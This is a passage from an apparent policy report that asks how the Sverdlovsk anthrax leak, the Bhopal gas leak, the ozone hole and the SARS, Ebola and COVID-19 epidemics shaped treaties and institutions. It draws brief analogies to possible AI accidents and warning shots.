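Meselson and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993. They interviewed victims' relatives and friends, read gravestones and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They worked out where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometres from a military microbiology site called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

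Five men who lived and worked outside the strip helped establish the date. They had attended classes for army reservists at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Bad meat could not easily explain a pattern that followed the wind so closely.

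The scientists estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. They could not establish what the compound was making or what had gone wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, blamed a missing filter in an exhaust system. According to PBS, he also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. That figure looks too high, because between 1 and 2 per cent of the workers at a ceramics factory in the strip fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

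### Why the leak never became a focusing event

News of Sverdlovsk came out in pieces over fifteen years, whereas a focusing event in Birkland's sense reaches the public and policymakers at the same time. A newspaper run by Soviet émigrés printed the first report in October 1979 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American analysts then re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, according to the National Security Archive.

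In March 1980 the United States publicly asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. American agencies disagreed about how much the leak proved. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that most of them thought the site very probably still had an active weapons programme, while the State Department considered the evidence for current production inadequate. The accusation also came three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so it was easy to dismiss as propaganda. As late as 1988 Meselson and several of his later co-authors found the meat explanation plausible, though they wanted more evidence. They disproved it only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

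Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, the anthrax left no known trace outside the Soviet Union, so no foreign government had evidence on its own soil. Another Soviet accident stayed secret even longer than Sverdlovsk. A 1971 weapons test caused a smallpox outbreak near the Aral Sea that killed three people, and it became widely known only in 2002. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* concludes that secret state programmes have almost certainly had other accidents since 1975. Any comparison of disasters and treaties therefore leaves out an unknown number of disasters that led to no treaty because hardly anyone heard of them. An AI accident inside a company's or an army's own computers could be just as easy to hide.

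### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections, and the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, accepted a treaty without them. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation of Sverdlovsk.

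The suspicions about Sverdlovsk probably contributed to two modest measures. In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In September 1992, four months after Yeltsin's admission, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's biological sites. They visited some civilian sites but never settled the terms for visiting military ones, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

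A more ambitious effort began in 1995, when members started to negotiate a binding protocol on compliance. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had drafted a compromise. States would declare relevant sites, inspectors would visit some of them regularly, and members could request an investigation of suspicious activity. Speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported his text as the basis for an agreement.

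On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not accept the protocol even with changes. His statement, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would “Not Achieve its Objectives”* (2001), compared biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can list and visit them all. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would therefore see only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat, and American companies and biodefence laboratories would risk exposing their secrets. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable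 answers.

Supporters of the protocol wanted to make governments less sure that they could hide a weapons programme, a more modest aim than catching every secret one. The talks collapsed anyway, and Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, describe the quarrel over who was to blame. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, said the previous administration would probably have rejected the protocol too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the protocol. Defenders of the American decision also argued that the talks were heading for failure because some states would not agree to any text until others met their demands. Delegates could not finish a report on the session because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States.

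Two months later someone began mailing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The letters received enormous publicity in the United States, whose refusal had ended the talks, but they did not change its position. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and it put its effort into biodefence at home.

Members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw an opportunity for progress, partly because Russia praised the idea. But he reported in December that no action had followed, and that some experts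 increasingly thought true verification might be impossible.

The working group failed to finish its report that month, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By August 2026 delegates had agreed on most of the text, though NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. Agreement on the report would still not create an inspectorate. The draft lists subjects that further discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

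### The gas leak at Bhopal

Shortly after midnight on 3 December 1984, a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal began to release methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the plant's owner, Union Carbide India Limited. Water had apparently entered the tank and started a runaway reaction. The cooling system was off, the tower meant to burn escaping gas was under repair, and the equipment meant to neutralise it was on standby. About 30 tonnes escaped within an hour, and more than 500,000 people breathed the gas.

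Estimates of the death toll at Bhopal differ widely. The official number of immediate deaths was 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. Other estimates start at about 8,000, and some campaigners say 20,000, partly because they include people who died of related illnesses years later. In a 2006 affidavit, the government reported 558,125 injuries, of which 3,900 were severe and permanently disabling.

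In March 1985 India passed a law that let the government represent all the victims. The government sued Union Carbide in the United States, but an American court sent the case back to India. In 1989 the company settled for 470 million dollars, about 840 dollars for each injury in the later count. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former employees of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison, but soon released them on bail.

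### Stronger rules at home, a weak treaty abroad

Union Carbide made the chemical that leaked at Bhopal in Institute, West Virginia, too, so Americans could easily imagine a similar accident. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical there left more than a hundred people needing treatment. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to tell local authorities which hazardous chemicals they store and to report dangerous releases immediately. Many factories must also report every year how much of each listed toxic substance they release, and the government publishes the figures. Some states and cities already had right-to-know laws, so campaigners had a model ready. Bhopal probably explains why Congress adopted it nationally when it did, which fits Kingdon's account.

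Chemical companies also tried to restore their reputation. The Canadian industry launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the American industry adopted it in 1988. Members promise to follow codes on safety, emergency planning and openness with their neighbours. Unlike INPO, the American nuclear industry's inspection body, the programme at first had no teams to check whether members followed the codes. In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that American members were improving their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies. The American association later required outside audits.

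The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted the main global treaty eight and a half years after Bhopal. Its *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993) requires employers to identify and control the dangers at high-risk sites and prepare emergency plans. A country that bans a hazardous technology because it could cause a major accident must make its reasons available to countries that import the technology. The convention does not cover military sites, so it would not have applied to Compound 19.

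The convention needed only two ratifications to take effect. UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents (ILO Convention No. 174)* shows that Sweden ratified it in 1994 and Armenia in 1996, and it came into force a year later. India ratified it in 2008. Only about twenty of the ILO's 187 members have ratified it, and the United States, China and Japan have not. That number somewhat understates workers' protection, because European Union law imposes similar duties on member states that never ratified the convention.

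### The durability test

| Response | Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Still working ten years on? | Used in the next emergency? | Changed the conduct that matters? | Survived a major power's hostility or exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports on biological sites and outbreaks (1986) | No penalty for failing to report | Yes, though many states have not reported regularly | No clear case | Little. The Soviet Union continued its secret programme | Not clearly tested |
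| Visits agreed by Russia, the United States and Britain (1992) | No | No | No | Little | No. Russia never opened its military sites |
| Compliance protocol (rejected in 2001) | Never adopted | No | No | No | No. The United States rejected it |
| US right-to-know law (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unevenly, in local chemical accidents | Partly. Reported toxic releases fell | Does not apply, as it is a domestic law |
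| Responsible Care (1985) | Not binding in law. The industry pays for it | Yes | Does not apply | Unclear | Does not apply |
| ILO convention (1993) | Yes, for about twenty states | Yes | Does not apply | Unclear, as several of the largest producers stayed out | Not tested |

It is too early to judge the working group of 2022.

### Which explanation fits which disaster

Secrecy is a good explanation for the inaction on Sverdlovsk until 1992, but it cannot explain why members still did not agree on inspections in the next three decades, when the facts were known. The better explanation for those decades is that inspections would have been costly, intrusive and possibly ineffective, and that the United States refused them. Secrecy does not explain why Bhopal led to little international law, since photographs of the victims appeared around the world within days.

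At Bhopal it mattered more that the harm stayed inside one country. Two years later, in November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed pesticides into the Rhine, which carried them through several countries. The accident killed huge numbers of fish but no people. In 1992 European governments adopted a convention on industrial accidents with cross-border effects, and about forty parties have joined. Other things helped bring the convention about, including the Rhine countries' habit of cooperating, but the number of deaths clearly did not decide which accident got the stronger treaty. At Sverdlovsk, the absence of harm abroad mattered mainly because it made the secret easier to keep.

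The victims' lack of power could also partly explain why Bhopal led to little international law. Many lived in poor settlements beside the plant, and they waited a long time for little money. American law changed once Americans felt at risk. But India, a large state, acted for the victims and could have campaigned for a treaty. It concentrated on compensation instead. In Sverdlovsk the victims' families were also powerless, but largely because the state controlled what they could find out.

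Union Carbide's settlement only partly explains why Bhopal left little international law. It helped turn a dispute about safety into one about money, but it came more than four years after the leak, when the chance of a quick treaty, like those that followed Chernobyl, had probably passed.

The lack of a suitable agency mattered most in the Sverdlovsk case. Biological weapons had no counterpart to the IAEA, and in 1980 no international body had the authority to demand tissue samples from Sverdlovsk or enter Compound 19. After Bhopal, the ILO could at least draft a treaty, though it took until 1993. Its experience suggests that having an agency to draft a treaty does not make governments want to join it.

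## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people but led only to a weak treaty. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica had no known victims when British scientists reported it in May 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of the chemicals later found to have caused it, and every country has since joined. The cause was still unproven when governments signed, so it is unclear how much the discovery contributed to the treaty.

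### Eleven years of argument about a theory

Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine at that height could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, comes free again and breaks up another. Scientists thought the upper atmosphere contained very little chlorine, so the finding did not seem urgent.

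A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a large source. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Because they were so stable, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed them, and they drifted upwards until radiation broke them apart and released their chlorine. Some lasted for more than a century, so the damage would continue long after people stopped using them.

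The chemical industry attacked the hypothesis, and for years the evidence was weak. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. Congress nonetheless authorized the US government in 1977 to regulate any substance reasonably expected to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.

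The European Community, whose companies were major producers, led the opposition to international controls. Benedick says his delegation once came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Many poorer countries thought the matter did not concern them, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other governments to join them in restricting CFCs in spray cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its companies room to grow. The delegates could not agree, so they decided to keep working on a separate CFC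 protocol and to hold a conference on it in 1987 if possible.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published their measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone levels in September and October were about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result was so hard to believe. According to Benedick, American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers rejected readings so far below the models' predictions.

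Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries promised to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals found mainly in fire extinguishers.

### Whether the hole created the urgency

The Option Space treats the ozone hole as a warning shot that created public and political urgency after ten years of successful industry lobbying. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* (2021), from the Canadian research institute IISD, describes a worldwide media sensation, with rumours of blind sheep and fears for the eyesight of scientists at the South Pole. IISD also credits the hole's discovery with spurring governments to adopt controls.

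Benedick gives a different account. He calls the hole alarming, but says most scientists considered it an anomaly during the negotiations. It did not fit the models of ozone loss and could have had a natural cause. In his view, the protocol was preventive action against a danger that was still theoretical, and "not a response to harmful developments or events". Similarly, the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) describes both ozone treaties as precautionary measures taken before the science was settled.

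The dates support Benedick's account of how the negotiations began. Governments had already planned a protocol on CFCs and set a target year before the discovery was published, and they signed in the target year. The publication also did not quickly change the minds of the main opponents. Benedick says the British government, for political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, and American chemical companies funded it instead.

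The treaty's terms also fit his account. Scientists later worked out that merely stabilising the amount of chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere would have made the Antarctic loss permanent. Halving CFC use would not even have stabilised that amount, because the chemicals last so long. Negotiators who believed CFCs had caused the hole would have had little reason to think such a cut was enough. The cut made more sense as a compromise based on the models, which predicted slow losses over many decades.

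But ministers can worry about something their scientific advisers have not explained. In March 1985 governments could not agree on any controls, and thirty months later they agreed to halve production. The hole was reported between those dates, but a major scientific assessment by about 150 researchers and a change of position by American industry also came in that period, so the hole was one of several possible reasons for the agreement. Benedick also had a reason to emphasise foresight, because he was using the treaty to argue for acting on climate change before all the evidence was in. The hole probably made a strong agreement easier to reach, but some kind of protocol was likely without it.

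The hole had a much clearer effect once scientists could explain it. While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, researchers were flying instruments over Antarctica. They announced preliminary results about two weeks after the signing, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs and halons were responsible for the hole. The models had missed it because they didn't account for reactions on the particles of clouds that form high over Antarctica in extreme cold. These reactions convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns in spring.

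The same panel found that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and other heavily populated regions between 1969 and 1986. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced within days that it would stop making the chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Governments had known about the hole since 1985, so the new evidence about its cause and about ozone loss over populated regions best explains why they went so much further.

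The ozone hole is a borderline case of a focusing event. It had formed gradually since the late 1970s, but the public and most officials learned of it suddenly and at about the same time. It meets Birkland's condition of revealing possible greater harm to come. But its harm did not fall on any particular community, and until 1988 nobody could say with confidence that people had caused the hole.

### Substitutes that were known but not on sale

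In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. The companies also had commercial reasons. Congress had already given regulators the power to act against CFCs, so American producers might face strict rules at home that their European competitors could avoid. A treaty would apply to both. CFCs also made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so losing them did not threaten the company.

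Sources disagree about whether the substitutes were ready. The Option Space says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives, which turned the company from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. Benedick says that the race for substitutes began after the signing, and that the best technology of the time could not meet the treaty's first targets. Both are partly right. DuPont had studied alternatives in the late 1970s and then largely stopped, because they cost more than CFCs and few customers would have paid extra. Chemists knew of promising compounds in 1987, but companies had not built the factories to produce them in bulk.

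The treaty made those factories worth building, because every producer could now expect the market for CFCs to shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. Some CFC users worked on alternatives without waiting for the chemical companies. AT&T and a small Florida firm found that a substance made from citrus fruit could clean electronic circuit boards, and Nortel, IBM and Motorola changed their manufacturing processes. The phase-out cost much less than governments had expected.

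CFC producers had to believe that they could develop replacements and profit from them, and that their competitors would face the same limits. That condition is easier to meet than having a finished solution when a crisis begins. The owners of old nuclear reactors, by contrast, had nothing new to sell when Switzerland proposed its safety amendment after Fukushima.

### Rules that could become stricter

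The drafters expected the science to change, so they set up independent expert panels to review the evidence regularly and gave members a quick way to act on the results. Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the industrialised and the developing countries. In practice, members have always decided by consensus. An adjustment takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice. It binds all members, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

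Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members have used both procedures repeatedly, and the list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90. Partly because of the treaty, many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well.

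Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in January 1989, and later changes also barred exports to them. A country outside the treaty would lose suppliers and customers, and the pressure to join grew with every new member.

Poorer countries needed a different incentive. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to meet the targets but little assurance of money, and China and India did not sign. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay for work such as converting factories in developing countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund was a later concession that brought in these two countries, the largest in the developing world, although The Option Space lists it among the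 tools in the proposed treaty.

### The ozone layer in 2026

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. These chemicals take decades to leave the atmosphere, so the ozone layer recovers much more slowly than production falls. Since about 2000 their level over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared.

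The most recent full scientific assessment dates from 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment found that if countries keep their current policies, ozone should return to 1980 levels by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

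The hole's size in any single year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air. It also says ozone concentrations inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

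However, the protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its members assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade. Members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

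### The durability test

| Question | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Multilateral Fund (1990) | Kigali Amendment on HFCs (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| Still working ten years on? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it has been in force only since 2019 |
| Used in the next emergency? | Yes, when banned emissions rose in the 2010s | Does not apply | Does not apply |
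| Changed the conduct that matters? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Survived a major power's hostility or exit? | Not tested by an exit | Not tested by an exit | Not tested by an exit |

The nearest thing to a later emergency began in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Other members pressed China for an explanation, Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and the emissions soon fell back. Independent monitoring was essential to this response but is now a weak point. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring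 stations or stronger measures against illegal trade.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on 695 million dollars for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, but only 360 million of it is new money. They had approved 965 million for the previous three years. In July an expert panel estimated that the fund would need between 1.28 and 1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates did not think it met the real need.

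The Montreal Protocol has the best record of changing conduct of any treaty considered so far. It changed which chemicals the main producers made and most of the world's refrigerators contained, and it is still doing so. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Members took on that extra obligation almost thirty years after the signing, when few people outside the field were still thinking about ozone. One would not expect this from Downs's account. But the case only partly tests his argument about costs, because most people never had to give up anything they noticed. They kept buying refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers changed the chemicals inside.

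## Pandemics: SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Governments built the ozone treaties from nothing in the 1980s, but for infectious disease they already had the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN health agency they had founded in 1948. Three epidemics between 2003 and 2020 exposed its weaknesses. After SARS, its members adopted stricter binding rules within two years. After Ebola, they gave it an emergency programme and a reserve fund. COVID-19 killed far more people than either and led to a treaty that countries still could not sign in December 2026.

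### SARS revives a stalled reform

Long before SARS, the International Health Regulations, which date from 1951, required governments to report certain diseases to the WHO and limited the travel and trade restrictions they could impose in response. By the 1990s the list covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so governments had no duty to report an outbreak of Ebola or a new disease. Governments often hid even the listed diseases because other countries tended to overreact. When India reported plague in 1994, some countries cancelled flights and stopped buying Indian goods.

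In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, called for a revision of the International Health Regulations. WHO staff circulated a draft in 1998 and tested a system in which doctors reported groups of symptoms instead of named diseases. The trial went badly, and few governments took much interest. By 2003 governments still had not agreed on a text.

SARS, a severe pneumonia from a new coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials told the WHO little until the following February. That month an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The WHO issued a global alert in March and later advised travellers to postpone trips to several affected places, including Toronto. The International Health Regulations gave it no clear authority to do this, and Canada protested.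 By July health authorities had contained the virus through isolation and quarantine, after it had infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 770.

In May 2003, before the epidemic was over, the Assembly set up a group of governments to finish the revision. It adopted the new Regulations in May 2005, and they entered into force in June 2007. SARS almost certainly explains the timing, though the return of avian influenza in Asia added to the pressure. Much of the content predated SARS. For example, WHO staff had been following rumours of outbreaks on the internet since the 1990s, and the new text gave this practice a legal basis. As with the Moscow–Washington hotline, a crisis revived a proposal that had been stalled for years.

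### What the 2005 Regulations require

The new Regulations no longer depend on a short list of diseases. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual health event by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

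If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Governments must report a few diseases, including SARS and new types of human influenza, whatever the answers. These rules are much more precise than the 1986 nuclear notification convention, which sets no deadline in hours.

The WHO also no longer has to wait for a government to report an outbreak. It may act on press reports and other unofficial sources and ask the government to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it won't cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other states. The WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. The declaration comes with non-binding advice on matters such as travel.

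The Regulations apply to every WHO member that does not reject them within a fixed period, so they soon covered almost every country without a long ratification campaign.

Compliance has been uneven. Mexico reported a new influenza virus quickly in April 2009, and the WHO declared its first emergency within days. Several countries then banned Mexican pork, although pork did not spread the disease. States had also promised to build basic systems for detecting and handling outbreaks by 2012, but only 42 said they had done so by the deadline. By 2014 the number was 64, about a third of the states. The Regulations contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

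The rules on travel have fared worst. A state that goes well beyond the WHO's advice is supposed to explain its reasons, and many have not. This weakens the duty to report outbreaks, because a government that reports one honestly can expect to lose trade and tourists at once, while most of the benefit goes to other countries.

### Ebola and a late declaration

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified it in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that month that the outbreak was unprecedented, and in June that it was out of control. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an international emergency on 8 August, nearly five months after the virus was identified and after more than 900 people had died.

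Internal e-mails that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. The WHO was also short of money. After the 2008 financial crisis, it had cut its budget for outbreaks and other crises from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15.

Governments then worked around the WHO. In September 2014 the UN Security Council called the Ebola epidemic, which eventually killed more than 11,300 people, a threat to international peace, and the UN set up its first emergency mission for a health crisis. The United States, Britain and France sent troops to support the response. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the organization had not recommended.

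Several panels investigated, including one appointed by the WHO and led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In July 2015 it found that the delay in declaring an emergency was unjustifiable and that the WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. It also blamed member states for failing to build the systems they had promised. It recommended a single emergency unit, a contingency fund of $100 million and a 5 per cent rise in membership dues. A panel from Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reached similar conclusions that November and proposed moving the decision on declaring emergencies to a standing committee better protected from political pressure.

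A committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza pandemic had already proposed a fund of the same size in 2011 and warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The 2009 pandemic had turned out milder than people feared, and members had not acted on the proposal. The Assembly created the fund in May 2015, and a year later it approved the WHO Health Emergencies Programme, with its own staff and a single chain of command. It did not move the power to declare emergencies. The Ebola epidemic is the best explanation for both reforms, because the same proposals had failed to win support only four years earlier.

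### What happened to the Ebola money

Two years after the Assembly created the contingency fund, donors had given less than half of the 100 million dollars. In 2017 members raised their dues by 3 per cent, less than the Stocking panel had asked for. Even so, when Ebola reappeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the fund let the WHO release money almost immediately, without first appealing to donors.

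The emergencies programme also did better than its predecessor. A second Congolese outbreak began that August in an area with active armed groups. The WHO sent hundreds of staff, and health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people. About 2,300 people died, but the virus hardly spread beyond the country. The WHO was still slow to declare an emergency. Its expert committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, and the director-general made one only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began.

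The World Bank's response to Ebola was less successful. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold bonds to investors, who would lose money if an epidemic met certain conditions, and the Bank would give that money to affected countries. The bonds paid nothing for the Congolese outbreak, partly because too few people had died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had spread around the world. The Bank closed the facility in 2021.

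### COVID-19 as a slow, long event

The WHO learned of COVID-19 partly as the 2005 Regulations intended. On 31 December 2019 its staff noticed a statement on the Wuhan health authority's website, and the next day they asked China for information. China replied on 3 January but did not confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January. The expert committee could not agree at its first meeting whether to call it an emergency, and the WHO declared one on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, later concluded that the declaration could have come a week earlier and that many governments then wasted February.

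DeLeo and colleagues, who judged COVID-19 a poor fit for Birkland's definition of a focusing event, also measured how much attention it drew. They counted mentions of new infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each of 103 quarters between 1995 and 2020, and compared the counts with the number of cases in each outbreak. They measured the effect of a typical rise in cases, defined as one standard deviation for that disease.

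| Disease | Typical rise in cases | More entries in the *Congressional Record* | More stories in the *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 1.7 million | Almost 70 per cent | More than 300 per cent |
| SARS | About 685 | 16 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Avian influenza | About 8 | 32 per cent | No clear effect |
| Ebola, 2014 | About 1,526 | No clear effect | 39 per cent |

The study takes these percentages directly from the coefficients of its statistical model. The usual conversion would make the COVID-19 figures much larger but barely change the others. Either way, COVID-19 had the largest effect on both. A handful of human cases of avian influenza held the attention of Congress when experts thought something much worse might follow. A warning shot in AI would have to hold attention in a similar way.

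With only nine months of data on COVID-19, DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the pandemic receded. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the second Trump administration left it largely unstaffed.

The length of the pandemic also affected diplomacy. Governments wrote the Chernobyl conventions while farmers were still dealing with the fallout. But they opened talks on a pandemic treaty almost two years after COVID-19 appeared, and finished them two years after the WHO declared the emergency over.

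### From a special session to a treaty

Charles Michel, who then chaired the meetings of European Union leaders, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. On 1 December 2021, a special session of the World Health Assembly set up a body to negotiate one. Days earlier, South African scientists had reported the Omicron variant, and many countries had then banned flights from southern Africa. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine. Many governments of poorer countries concluded that they were expected to share information about new viruses quickly and then wait for the medicines.

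Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline and agreed on a text in April 2025, after the United States had left the talks. According to *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (Le Poidevin, 2025), Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, insisted on a vote. On 19 May, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against, and eleven abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full Assembly adopted it the next day.

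Most of the duties in the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) give governments a lot of discretion. Each party must have plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including measures to reduce the spread of disease from animals to people and to manage risks in laboratories, but these duties are "subject to the availability of resources". Parties must also promote technology transfer to manufacturers in poorer countries, but only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken.

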